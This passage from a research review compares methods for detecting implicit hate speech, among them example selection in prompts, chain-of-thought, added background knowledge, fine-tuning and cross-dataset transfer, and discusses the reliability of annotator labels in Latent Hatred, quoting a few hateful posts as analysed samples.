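Some models that scored very badly without examples had done much better in earlier experiments when the prompt included one example per class. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, asked whether the choice of examples matters. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, without changing its weights, and tested it on Latent Hatred.

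They tried four ways of choosing examples from the labelled training tweets:

- at random
- by shared words, with rare words counting for more
- by target, in which the model first guesses the group a tweet is about and then receives examples about the same or a similar group
- adaptively, starting with the examples chosen by target and replacing them with those chosen by shared words if they are too unlike the new tweet and the model has based its answer on a quoted phrase of one to three words.

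They chose the similarity cut-off for the adaptive method by checking which value worked best on a separate set of labelled tweets. The table shows the results with eight examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Macro-F1 | Hateful tweets caught, % | Harmless tweets flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 76.0 | 34.0 |
| Random | 70.5 | 75.7 | 32.1 |
| Shared words | 73.8 | 74.7 | 25.6 |
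| Same or similar target | 73.4 | 73.4 | 25.3 |
| Adaptive | 76.8 | 77.7 | 22.6 |

Random examples barely helped, so Qwen must already have been able to follow the answer format. Relevant examples reduced false alarms by about a quarter with little loss of recall. The adaptive method reduced them by a third and detected slightly more hateful tweets. Changing the threshold normally reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the examples must have helped the model distinguish hateful tweets from non-hateful ones.

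They may have done this by showing how annotators had labelled similar tweets. Choosing examples by overall meaning worked slightly worse than choosing them by shared words (72.3 against 73.8), which fits the earlier finding that word patterns alone can predict many of the corpus's labels. The method does not train the model, but it needs the same large set of labelled tweets as fine-tuning does.

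The wording of the question affected F1 even more than the examples did. In a separate comparison, Kim and Lee gave Qwen the plain question and other prompt formats from Zhang and colleagues' study. With the plain question, Qwen's accuracy was 69.0% and its F1 for the hateful class was 43.9. With the prompt in the table's first row, which also had no examples, its accuracy works out at about 70%, but its F1 was about 66. If the mix of tweets was the same, Qwen identified only about 31% of the hateful ones with the plain question. Since its accuracy was similar with both prompts, most of the 22-point difference in F1 comes from how readily it answered "hateful".

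### Asking for an explanation first

Nghiem and Daumé (2024), in *HateCOT*, tested whether written reasoning helps by asking models to explain each post before labelling it. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, before any further training. The prompt defined each label but included no examples.

Both models did better on HateCheck and HateXplain when they gave an explanation before answering. Explaining first made them worse on Latent Hatred, both at separating implicit hate, explicit hate and harmless tweets and at sorting implicit hate into its six categories. Two smaller models could not produce explanations.

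Nghiem and Daumé point to the covert nature of the posts in Latent Hatred. Most HateCheck sentences contain openly hateful wording, which a word-by-word explanation will find. The words in an implicitly hateful post look harmless, so explaining their literal meaning can lead a model to the wrong label. A language model also generates its label as a continuation of the preceding text, so a mistaken explanation makes a mistaken label more likely. Llama 3 made this kind of error in Muti and colleagues' tests.

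The labels may also have contributed. An explanation can clarify what a tweet implies, but not how this corpus distinguishes irony from stereotypes. HateXplain also requires a fine distinction, between "hate" and "offensive", and explanations helped there, so the labels are unlikely to be the whole reason.

How much prompting helps probably also depends on how capable the model is. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model than Llama 2, on 600 human-labelled ToxiGen statements, 100 about each of six groups. Chain-of-thought prompting raised average recall, the share of hateful statements the model detected, from 42.2% to 59.3%. The share of harmless statements it classified correctly fell only from 97.7% to 95.5%.

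The gain varied by group. Recall rose from 22% to 54% for statements about Asian people, but only from 35% to 46% for statements about Jewish people. A prompt with examples did better for the latter group, at 50%. These results support the idea that written reasoning can help a capable model find implied meanings, but they do not show that it would help on Latent Hatred, where harmless tweets are much harder to distinguish from hateful ones. In Kim and Lee's comparison on that dataset, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with chain-of-thought (62.2%) than with the plain question (69.0%).

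### Adding background knowledge

Researchers have given models background knowledge in increasingly elaborate ways. The experiments below use different test posts, measures and baselines, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

| Source of knowledge | Test posts and measure | Baseline | Result | Parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, 2021 | Latent Hatred, F1 | 70.4 (BERT) | 69.9 | Whole classifier |
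| ConceptNet, 2021 | Latent Hatred, F1 | 70.4 (BERT) | 69.3 | Whole classifier |
| Text by Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | Latent Hatred, macro-F1 | 72 (same classifier, no added text) | 71 to 75 | Small network |
| Community agents, 2026 | ToxiGen, balanced accuracy | 70.0 (zero-shot), 77.4 (chain-of-thought) | 86.0 | None |
| Method chosen by type of post, 2026 | Latent Hatred, accuracy | 64.5 (GPT-4, five examples) | 69.6 | BERT components |

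In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues used facts from two databases, Wikidata and ConceptNet, which record how people, places and concepts relate to one another. They matched words and short phrases in each tweet to database entries. Each entry already had a list of numbers summarising its links to other entries. The researchers averaged the lists for the matched entries and gave the classifier the result along with BERT's representation of the tweet.

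This did not help BERT detect hate, and it lowered macro-F1 on the six categories from 58.6 to about 54. But the method was a poor way to supply facts. Only 11,163 of the 22,584 tweets matched a Wikidata entry. An average of several entries also does not record who did what, so it cannot express a statement such as "critics accused Disney of preferring foreign workers". ElSherief and colleagues suggest that a detector may need to reason about how the entities in a tweet relate to one another. Their result is only weak evidence about whether facts would help in a usable form.

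*Background written for each post.* In 2025, *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* replaced the databases with text that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about each tweet. The researchers asked Gemini for objective background on the people, events and implied meanings, without telling it that the text would help to detect hate. They then gave the tweet and the background to a small trained classifier.

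The benefit depended on how the background was combined with the tweet. Converting the two into numbers separately and then joining the numbers raised macro-F1 from 72 to 75. Adding the background to the end of the tweet gave 73, and having Gemini rewrite the tweet to include it gave 71. The background averaged 78 tokens, the word-like units that models process, against 17 for the tweet, so it could easily outweigh the tweet. With the same classifier, ConceptNet features reached 74, only one point below the best result with generated text. Using the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about named entities lowered the score to 70.

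The added text also caused new errors. The classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without the text, including "Yes kill all Christians". The researchers suggest that a long, neutral description made such posts look like information. The classifier also flagged 187 harmless tweets that it had previously judged correctly. One warned people against becoming a "groyper", a follower of a US far-right movement. The background on the movement was relevant, but it apparently led the classifier to mistake the warning for support.

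*Agents that represent a community.* Gajewska and colleagues used a system that retrieves background information only when the model requests it. One instance of Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as a moderator. It receives a post and the name of the group the post is about, then outputs an initial classification and whether to consult a second instance. If it requests a consultation, the system retrieves Wikipedia pages about the group and uses them to set up a second instance that responds from that group's perspective. The moderator then makes the final classification.

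The system's average recall was 75%, compared with 42% for zero-shot prompting, 51% with examples and 59% with chain-of-thought. It correctly classified 96.9% of harmless statements, about as many as the simpler prompts did. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 86%. Naming the group did not reveal the label here, because the harmless statements in ToxiGen are also about the groups.

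This is the largest gain from added knowledge in any of these studies, but the Wikipedia pages may not have caused it. Consulting a second instance also gives the model a second look at the post, and asking that instance to speak for the targeted group may make it more likely to see harm. Gajewska and colleagues did not test a second instance without the pages. Without advice, the moderator caught none of the hateful statements about LGBTQ people, while the same model with a simple zero-shot prompt caught 43% of them. The moderator's instructions must have made it unusually unlikely to label a statement hateful without advice, so chain-of-thought prompting is a fairer comparison than the moderator alone. The percentages also imply that the test included only about 40 to 57 hateful statements about each group.

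Two of the remaining errors are hard to explain by missing facts. One involved the question of why women were still fighting when they already had the right to vote. The system treated it as factual and missed the suggestion that women have nothing left to complain about.

*A different method for each type of post.* Wang and colleagues argue that no single method suits all implicit hate. Their framework, published in August 2026, sorts posts into three types:

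- "Shallow" posts can be judged from their wording, such as a remark that Black people should go back to the cotton fields.
- "Targeted" posts depend on a hidden reference, as in "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which may allude to enslaved people thrown overboard.
- "Context-dependent" posts are ambiguous without their setting, such as a comment on how "brave" a woman is for wearing something.

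A BERT model trained on five examples of each type sorts the posts, and a second BERT model labels the shallow ones. For targeted posts, GPT-4 writes an explanation of the reference, and another BERT model takes the post and explanation as input. That model is trained first on a few labelled posts and then on its own guesses about the test posts. For context-dependent posts, GPT-4 guesses the missing context and follows written rules that it revised after reviewing its answers on ten labelled posts.

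On Latent Hatred, the framework had an accuracy of 69.6% and an F1 of 71.5%, each about five points higher than GPT-4 given five examples. Another system, DuPL, in which a model debates possible hateful meanings, had a lower accuracy of 66.9% but a higher F1 of 74.0%. When the framework used other models instead of GPT-4, its accuracy fell to 61.5% with Gemini 2.5 and 63.2% with DeepSeek-V3, both below GPT-4's accuracy with an ordinary prompt.

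Wang and colleagues also tried each method on every type of post, which tests more directly whether missing knowledge causes errors. The table shows accuracy on Latent Hatred.

| Method | Shallow | Targeted | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 63.7 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| BERT with GPT-4's explanations and self-training | 52.6 | 81.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4 with written rules | 71.0 | 72.5 | 68.1 |

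Adding explanations and self-training raised BERT's score on targeted posts by 21 points and lowered its score on shallow posts, as expected if BERT lacked the facts behind hidden references. But the experiment did not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the self-training. The score on targeted posts also fell from 81.2% to 75.3% when human annotators, instead of the sorting model, decided which posts were targeted, so part of the gain depended on which posts the model chose.

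GPT-4, however, was about as accurate on Latent Hatred posts with hidden references as on those that supposedly needed no outside knowledge, as the last row shows. On SBIC it was more accurate on shallow posts (88.8%) than on targeted ones (81.6%). Missing facts may therefore explain some of its errors on SBIC, but they are unlikely to be its main problem on Latent Hatred. GPT-4 also wrote the explanations from memory, so it already had the knowledge in those that helped BERT.

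### What the gains suggest about the causes

Missing knowledge is a convincing reason for the poor performance of small classifiers such as BERT, which improved when given a larger model's explanations of hidden references. The evidence is weaker for large prompted models. Gemini's improvement on ToxiGen is consistent with missing knowledge, but some or all of the gain could have come from a second opinion from another perspective.

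The results on Latent Hatred suggest that the models' threshold for calling a post hateful and the way the corpus was labelled matter more than missing background knowledge. Rewording the question changed Qwen's F1 by about 22 points but barely changed its accuracy. Adding the same sentence about implicit hate to the prompt helped a model that flagged too few posts and hurt one that flagged too many. Showing Qwen labelled tweets with similar words or targets raised its accuracy by nearly eight points, although the tweets weren't chosen for any facts they contained. Besides supplying context, the rules in Wang and colleagues' framework state that a post can be hateful without naming a group and that GPT-4 should treat the context it has guessed as real.

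The evidence on inference is mixed. Written reasoning improved Gemini's performance but worsened Llama 2's, and the experiment that supplied the implied meaning directly was too flawed to be conclusive.

Even with the best choice of examples, Qwen mislabelled more than a fifth of the tweets. Annotators had labelled one of these, "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", as hateful, but Qwen classified it as a personal opinion that did not promote discrimination. The disagreement was over whether such an opinion counts as hate, since understanding the tweet requires no knowledge of code words or historical facts.

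## What fine-tuning adds and whether it transfers

Fine-tuning can teach a classifier where a dataset's annotators drew the line between hate and opinion. It can also teach it which topics and phrases went with the "hateful" label in that dataset, which would raise its score without teaching it to recognize implied meaning. Testing the classifier on other datasets helps to separate these possibilities, because skill at recognizing implied meaning should carry over to new posts, while what it learned about one dataset's topics, wording and labelling rules mostly should not.

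### Scores on unseen datasets

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on either Latent Hatred or SBIC, then tested each classifier on all four main datasets. The table gives macro-F1 with ordinary training. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Classifier and training data | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Latent Hatred | 77.5 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 60.8 |
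| RoBERTa, Latent Hatred | 80.0 | 55.0 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| BERT, SBIC | 59.5 | 83.7 | 60.2 | 67.5 |
| RoBERTa, SBIC | 59.7 | 85.3 | 61.6 | 68.5 |

BERT trained on Latent Hatred scores 17 to 24 points lower on the other three datasets, and on DynaHate it does little better than guessing. RoBERTa scores 2.5 points higher than BERT on Latent Hatred but lower on the other three, so its advantage did not transfer. Its very low score on DynaHate may also reflect that Vidgen and colleagues had annotators write entries to fool a RoBERTa model.

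Fine-tuned classifiers can therefore do worse than prompted models on datasets they weren't trained on. GPT-3.5 scored 74.0 zero-shot on SBIC, 17 points more than the BERT trained on Latent Hatred, though GPT-3.5 labelled a balanced sample and BERT the full test set. On Latent Hatred, GPT-3.5 scored 72.0 and the BERT trained on SBIC scored 59.5. This advantage depends on a prompt that works, since Claude 3 Haiku scored very low on both datasets without examples. With one example per class, all four prompted models scored higher on SBIC than any classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on Latent Hatred. However, those examples came from SBIC, so they gave the prompted models a little information about its labels that the classifiers didn't have.

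Some of the drop comes from differences in what datasets label as hate, rather than from a failure to understand the text. The "hateful" label on SBIC usually records offensiveness, so a classifier that had learned to recognise attacks on protected groups would not flag personal insults and would be marked wrong. The same problem would arise on a platform whose rules differ from those used to label the training data.

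### When the boundary is in the wrong place

A classifier can also fail on a new dataset because its boundary between the classes is in the wrong place. A fine-tuned BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, and its output layer divides these lists into a hateful region and a harmless one. The lists for a new dataset may still fall into two groups, hateful and harmless, that the old boundary doesn't separate correctly.

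*HatePrototypes* tests this by replacing the boundary and leaving the model's weights unchanged. It averages the lists for 500 hateful training posts from the new dataset, does the same for 500 harmless ones, and gives each test post the label of the class whose average is more similar to the post's own list.

This raised macro-F1 from 43.4 to 71.4 for a BERT model trained on HateXplain and tested on SBIC. The model's representations already contained most of the information it needed, but the old boundary used it poorly. The gain was smaller for a BERT model trained on SBIC and tested on Latent Hatred, from 54.1 to 60.7. OPT-125M, a small generative model from Meta, improved from 51.5 to 66.9 on the same transfer.

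Even with new averages, models trained on other datasets scored only 57 to 67 on Latent Hatred, compared with 74 for BERT and 76 for OPT when trained on Latent Hatred itself. A misplaced boundary therefore explains only part of the loss on this corpus. The models trained on other datasets had especially low accuracy on incitement, at 40% to 58%. They missed calls to group solidarity such as "White Alabama is counting on you", which sound neutral or even positive. The corpus counts displays of in-group unity as incitement, so a model could miss such a tweet because it fails to detect the meaning or because it hasn't learned that labeling rule.

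### Training on posts that are easy to confuse

Some researchers have tried to improve transfer with contrastive training. Ordinary training penalizes errors on each post separately, so the classifier can lower its penalty by learning that certain topics tend to be hateful. Contrastive training adds a penalty based on pairs of posts, which moves the representations of matching posts closer together and those of non-matching posts further apart.

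The choice of non-matching posts affects what the classifier learns. If a hateful tweet about Black people is paired with a harmless one about football, the classifier can separate them by topic. It can't do that if the harmless tweet is also about Black people. Researchers call such a post a hard negative.

Kim and colleagues' method, LAHN, searches for hard negatives in a store of 512 to 2,048 recent training posts. For each post, the candidates are the stored posts with the opposite label. LAHN multiplies each candidate's similarity to the post by the probability that the model would mislabel the candidate, then keeps the 16 to 64 candidates with the highest products. For the matching example, it uses the same post encoded with slightly different random noise.

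For BERT trained on Latent Hatred, the LAHN method raised macro-F1 by 5.8 points on SBIC, 4.1 on DynaHate and 2.4 on ToxiGen, but by only 0.9 on Latent Hatred itself. One would expect this pattern if LAHN made the classifier rely less on cues specific to its training data. Macro-F1 on the other three datasets was still only 58 to 63.

Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, use the implied statements that annotators wrote for hateful posts. Their method, ImpSH, pulls each hateful post towards its implied statement. For a harmless post, it uses a version with some words replaced by synonyms. It then picks the nearest post with the opposite label that is slightly farther away than the match, and applies the penalty

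max(0, distance to match − distance to opposite post + margin).

Like the penalty used to train ImpScore, it falls to zero once the gap between the two distances reaches the margin.

Muhamad and Sari also trained a version that used synonym replacement for every post, to test whether the implied statements themselves helped. The table shows macro-F1 for models trained on Latent Hatred, averaged over four runs.

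| Model and training method | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| BERT, synonyms only | 77.8 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| BERT, implied statements | 78.3 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| HateBERT, ordinary | 76.5 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
| HateBERT, synonyms only | 77.2 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| HateBERT, implied statements | 76.4 | 65.0 | 60.8 |

The scores for ordinary BERT are within half a point of Kim and colleagues' scores, so more than one experiment has found poor transfer. Compared with synonyms alone, implied statements raised scores on the other datasets by 2 to 7 points, which is some of the better evidence that training on meaning helps a classifier generalise. They also slightly lowered HateBERT's score on Latent Hatred. The benefit was less reliable when the models were trained on SBIC, where implied statements changed HateBERT's scores on the other datasets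 by less than a point. SharedCon, an older method that groups posts with similar meanings, also beat ImpSH in some tests, including one in which BERT scored 65.2 on SBIC.

Muhamad and Sari describe their gains as modest and inconsistent. They found that the model could still treat posts as similar because they shared a topic, even when the writers took different stances. For example, it placed an attack on immigrants close to a post that condemned slurs.

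### Larger models transfer better, but not always

BERT and RoBERTa are small, and they may perform poorly partly because they learned too little before fine-tuning. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* tests larger embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The largest, NV-Embed, has 7 billion parameters and is based on the language model Mistral 7B. The researchers added a small classifier to it and trained both parts on Latent Hatred. They also tried training only the classifier, and fine-tuned generative models such as Llama 3 for comparison.

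The table shows macro-F1 scores, with Kim and colleagues' BERT in the first row. The two studies prepared some datasets differently, so small differences between the first row and the others mean little.

| Model and training data | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Latent Hatred | 77.5 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Latent Hatred | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
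| NV-Embed, Latent Hatred, classifier only | 79.8 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| NV-Embed, Latent Hatred | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| NV-Embed, same dataset as the test | 81.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 86.7 |

When both models are trained on Latent Hatred, NV-Embed outscores BERT by less than four points on that dataset, but by about 20 points on SBIC and DynaHate and 24 on ToxiGen. Testing only on Latent Hatred would have hidden most of this difference. For NV-Embed, training on Latent Hatred worked almost as well on ToxiGen as training on ToxiGen itself. The Latent Hatred labels must therefore contain much that applies to other datasets, even though BERT didn't learn it.

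Much of the improvement came from NV-Embed's existing representations. With its weights frozen and only the classifier trained, it scored 72.7 on SBIC, far more than a fully fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning the whole model added another 4 to 8 points on the unseen datasets, so some of what the model learned from Latent Hatred applies beyond that corpus.

Size alone cannot explain the result, because Llama 3 8B is slightly larger than NV-Embed and transferred little better than BERT. Embedding models learn to compare whole texts by meaning, which may suit the task better. The training methods also differed. The researchers fine-tuned NV-Embed by training a small set of added weights, but they describe fine-tuning the generative models in full, which could have overwritten more of what those models had learned. They found no mention of the hate speech datasets in the embedding models' training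 details, but Mistral 7B could still have been trained on some of the posts earlier.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. When the researchers trained only the classifier on SBIC, NV-Embed scored 85.6 on SBIC, 77.0 on ToxiGen and 63.6 on Latent Hatred.

NV-Embed also kept some of the shortcuts of smaller classifiers. After training on Latent Hatred, it was confident and correct about tweets that called for deporting immigrants, but it tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people. It more often missed hate in discussions of the US far right. It gave "They are stupid" a hate probability of 0.41. The probability rose to 0.53 when the subject was white people and 0.69 when it was Jews, a difference between the two groups that is hard to justify.

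### Training on explanations and a few hundred labels

Nghiem and Daumé tested whether training on other hate speech datasets prepares a model for Latent Hatred. Their training set, HateCOT, has 52,137 posts from eight datasets, including SBIC and ToxiGen. For each post, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations of the human label, based on the dataset's definitions and the annotators' notes. The models learned to write an explanation and then a label.

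This fine-tuning helped Llama 2 much more on explicit hate than on Latent Hatred. Without any labels from the test datasets, the 7-billion-parameter version improved by a relative 24% on HateCheck and 26% on HateXplain, but by only 10% at telling implicit hate, explicit hate and harmless tweets apart. The 13-billion-parameter version also improved by about 10% on that task. Nghiem and Daumé call the results of all their models "non-competitive" at sorting implicit hate into six categories. The tweets in that task were already known to be hateful, so the results don't show that the models failed to detect implicit hate.

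A few labels from the target dataset helped only one kind of model with the categories. With 256 labelled tweets per category, COT-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model related to FLAN-T5, reached a macro-F1 of 56, while both Llama 2 models stayed below 30.

Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, used the same number of labels but added a second training step. They took models already trained on HateCOT and fine-tuned them on up to 256 labelled posts per class. They then had each model write explanations for the correct label and for every wrong one, and used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer the explanations for the correct label. This gives the model several comparisons for each labelled post without more human labels.

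The table shows macro-F1 on Latent Hatred. The three classes are implicit hate, explicit hate and harmless.

| Model | Labelled posts used | Three classes | Six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SMARTER | 256 per class | 69 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, labels only | Full training set | 62 | 67 |
| ModernBERT, labels only | Full training set | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 60 | 57 |
| GPT-5-chat | None | 51 | 58 |
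| GPT-4.1 | 16-shot prompt | 63 | 38 |
| GPT-5-chat | 16-shot prompt | 60 | 40 |

On the three classes, SMARTER used 7% of the labels and beat training on the full dataset. This doesn't show that more labels are harmful, because the training differed in other ways too. SMARTER's training posts were evenly divided among the classes, which may have helped its macro-F1, since explicit hate counts for a third of that score but makes up only about 5% of the corpus. The full-dataset models were also trained without explanations or HateCOT.

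The gap between prompted and trained models was smaller here than is usually reported. GPT-4.1 was within two points of both classifiers trained on the full dataset, and GPT-5-chat came within two points of SMARTER on the six categories. Nghiem and colleagues' prompt format includes definitions of the categories, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 26 on the same categories without definitions. The models and test posts differ, but the contrast fits the view that much of Gemini's low score came from not having the corpus's rules.

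Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-5-chat's score on the three classes by nine points but lowered its score on the six categories by 18. Results also varied with the choice of examples, with a standard deviation of 11 points for both GPT models on the six categories. Fine-tuning on a few hundred labels taught the categories more reliably than putting examples in the prompt.

### How much of the gain is general

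Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) measured what fine-tuning teaches more directly in *From Specialization to Generalization*. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on other datasets, and after fine-tuning on the target dataset as well. They combined 36 English datasets into about 650,000 training examples, phrased as instructions such as a question about whether a text is hateful. They tested the fully trained model, HIPPO, on 17 tasks from nine datasets, and trained nine more versions, each without one of those datasets.

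The table shows macro-F1 for the five main yes-or-no tasks, followed by averages. Some of the 17 tasks, such as rewriting toxic text politely, use other scores.

| Task | Zero-shot | Trained without the target dataset | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (AMI18) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| Hateful or offensive posts (HASOC19) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| Hate against women or immigrants (HatEval19) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
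| Offensive language (OffensEval20) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

The share of the gain that comes from general skill is roughly

(score without the target dataset − zero-shot score) / (fully trained score − zero-shot score).

For all 17 tasks, the general share is 6.0 / 19.9, or about 30%. The other 70% appeared only when the model could train on the target dataset. For the five yes-or-no tasks, the general share is 5.8 / 10.8, or about 54%.

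The share is lower for the full set because many of the other tasks use categories or rules found in few other datasets. One HatEval19 task asks whether a tweet is targeted. Under its guidelines, only attacks on an individual count, while other datasets also include attacks on groups. The average score on the pair of tasks that includes this question was 33.3 zero-shot, 29.3 after training on the other datasets, and 80.0 when HatEval19 was included in training. The model had learned a rule missing from its prompt, since Edman and colleagues left out definitions and guidelines. A fuller prompt might therefore have produced some of the gain counted as dataset-specific.

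The share also varies too much across the yes-or-no tasks to apply 54% to each one. Training on other datasets gave 88% of the total gain on misogyny, probably because several of them cover sexism, but it lowered the score on HASOC19 and HatEval19. General skill overlaps with what a model can learn from the target dataset. Models trained on one dataset at a time averaged 68.0 across the 17 tasks, so adding all the other data raised the average by only 2.3 points.

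A larger prompted model can match this kind of general training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which the researchers did not train on hate speech, averaged 74.6 on the five yes-or-no tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2 when trained without the target dataset, and outscored GPT-5-mini, by 3.6 points, only when its training included that dataset.

None of HIPPO's test sets focuses on implicit hate, and Edman and colleagues used Latent Hatred only to train the model to write implied statements. The general share for Latent Hatred could well be below the 54% found for other yes-or-no tasks. HateCOT training helped less on Latent Hatred than on explicit hate. On Latent Hatred, a BERT model trained on SBIC also did worse than one trained on Latent Hatred itself, and a new boundary based on 1,000 Latent Hatred labels closed only about a third of that gap.

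## How far disputed human labels explain the gap

When annotators have mislabelled a tweet, a prompted model that classifies it correctly is marked wrong, while a fine-tuned classifier may be marked right because it has learned the annotators' habits, including mistaken ones. Labelling errors could therefore explain some of the gap in their scores.

Random labelling mistakes would shrink the gap. Suppose annotators mislabelled 10% of posts at random. Measured against those labels, a detector that was right 80% of the time would score 74%, and one that was right 70% of the time would score 66%, so a ten-point gap would become eight. Label errors favour the trained classifier only if they follow a pattern it can learn, such as annotators marking every mention of a far-right group as hateful.

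### How often the Latent Hatred annotators agreed

Three crowd workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. ElSherief and colleagues report that at least two of them agreed on 95.3% of tweets and all three agreed on 45.6%. At least two workers will agree unless all three choose different labels. If the workers had answered at random, in the same proportions as the final labels, they would still have reached a majority on about 95% of tweets and been unanimous on about 35%.

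Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is how often pairs of annotators agreed and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper gives no kappa for the crowd workers, but the published shares imply that pairs of workers agreed about 62% of the time. If individual votes were split like the final labels, chance agreement would be 55% and kappa about 0.16. It could be at most 0.43, if all three answers were equally common. ElSherief and colleagues instead report an intraclass correlation of 0.616 and call the agreement moderate, but the version they used measures the reliability of an average over many raters, which is higher than that of one.

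On tweets where at least two of the three workers agreed, a randomly chosen worker would match the final label about 83% of the time, even though that worker's own vote helped decide it. BERT's accuracy was 78.3%, but it did not have to tell explicit hate from implicit hate, as the workers did. A detector that scores in the high 70s on this corpus is therefore not far below a single crowd worker.

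Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time when ElSherief and colleagues asked them to sort tweets into the finer categories. The researchers hired three research assistants and trained them on seven pilot batches. The assistants reached a kappa of 0.61 on 150 tweets and 0.55 on another 150 halfway through the work. Given how common each label was, two assistants would have agreed by chance on roughly 22% of tweets. Pairs actually chose the same label for about 69% of tweets at first and 65% later. Agreement was lowest for irony, with a kappa of 0.40 and later 0.31. This disagreement may explain part of Gemini's low score on irony, although a trained classifier did much better on the same labels.

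The assistants also marked 756 of the 4,909 tweets that crowd workers had called implicitly hateful (15%) as "not hate". Each assistant labelled a separate part of the data, so most of these tweets were each judged by only one assistant. The assistants' kappa for "not hate" was about 0.55, which implies that a second assistant would have confirmed the label only about 62% of the time.

The rejected tweets are probably still labelled hateful in the version of the corpus that many researchers use for yes-or-no tests. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* describes 21,480 tweets, of which 33%, or about 7,100, are implicitly hateful. That is some 750 more than the 6,346 left after the assistants' check and the later additions. If the rejected tweets are still labelled hateful, a detector that always agreed with the assistants would miss about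 9% of the posts labelled hateful, and its F1 could not exceed about 95. These disputed labels alone therefore can't explain scores in the 60s and 70s. Nobody reports a similar second check of the 13,291 tweets labelled harmless.

### The tweets that ChatGPT disputed

Huang and colleagues made the best-known case that the labels are partly to blame. In January 2023, they tested ChatGPT on 795 tweets from the Latent Hatred dataset, all labelled implicitly hateful. This was the test in which ChatGPT gave conflicting answers about Identity Evropa. They asked ChatGPT three times whether each tweet was hateful, and it gave a one-sentence explanation each time. They scored "yes" as 1, "no" as −1 and anything else as 0, then averaged the three scores. A positive average counted as hateful, a negative one as not hateful, and zero as uncertain.

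ChatGPT judged 636 tweets hateful (80%), 146 not hateful (18.4%) and 13 uncertain (1.6%). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, then re-rated the 159 tweets on which ChatGPT disagreed with the label or was uncertain. Some saw only the tweet, while others also saw ChatGPT's explanation or the corpus's implied statement. Three people rated each tweet in each condition, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

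| What the raters saw | Mean rating | Share of "hateful" votes if nobody answered "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | −0.41 | 30% |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 | 24% |
| Tweet and human-written implied statement | +0.29 | 65% |

Raters who saw only the tweet leaned towards ChatGPT's classification. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary readers are more likely to agree with ChatGPT when it differs from the human labels. They also warn that ChatGPT's explanations could mislead people when it is wrong.

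The evidence that ChatGPT's explanation changed the ratings is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a t-statistic of −13.75 for the shift from −0.41 to −0.52. Averages of three votes change in steps of a third, so they vary too much for such a small shift to produce that statistic. A t-statistic of that size would be plausible for the much larger difference between the two kinds of explanation.

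The implied statements moved the ratings in the other direction. They may have supplied a meaning that the raters had missed, but they may also have suggested the answer. The statement for the Identity Evropa tweet, for example, presents the tweet as hateful whether or not the reader can find that meaning in it. Huang and colleagues did not attach similar statements to harmless tweets to test how easily raters could be led.

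They also did not ask anyone to re-rate the 636 tweets that ChatGPT had called hateful. The original workers were unanimous on fewer than half of all tweets, so new raters might have rejected the original label on many of these too. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the −0.41 is specific to the tweets ChatGPT disputed.

### How much label errors could change ChatGPT's score

The test contained no harmless tweets, so the 80% measures only recall. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. On a balanced test, 80% recall would give an F1 of 0.89 if the model flagged no harmless tweets and 0.57 if it flagged all of them. The best BERT classifier of 2021 had a lower recall, 73%, but unlike ChatGPT's, its precision is known.

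If *w* of the 159 disputed labels were wrong and the other 636 were right, ChatGPT's true recall would be

636 / (795 − *w*).

| Wrong labels among the 159 disputed tweets | Truly hateful tweets | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 795 | 80% |
| About 55 | 740 | 86% |
| Half | about 715 | 89% |
| All | 636 | 100% |

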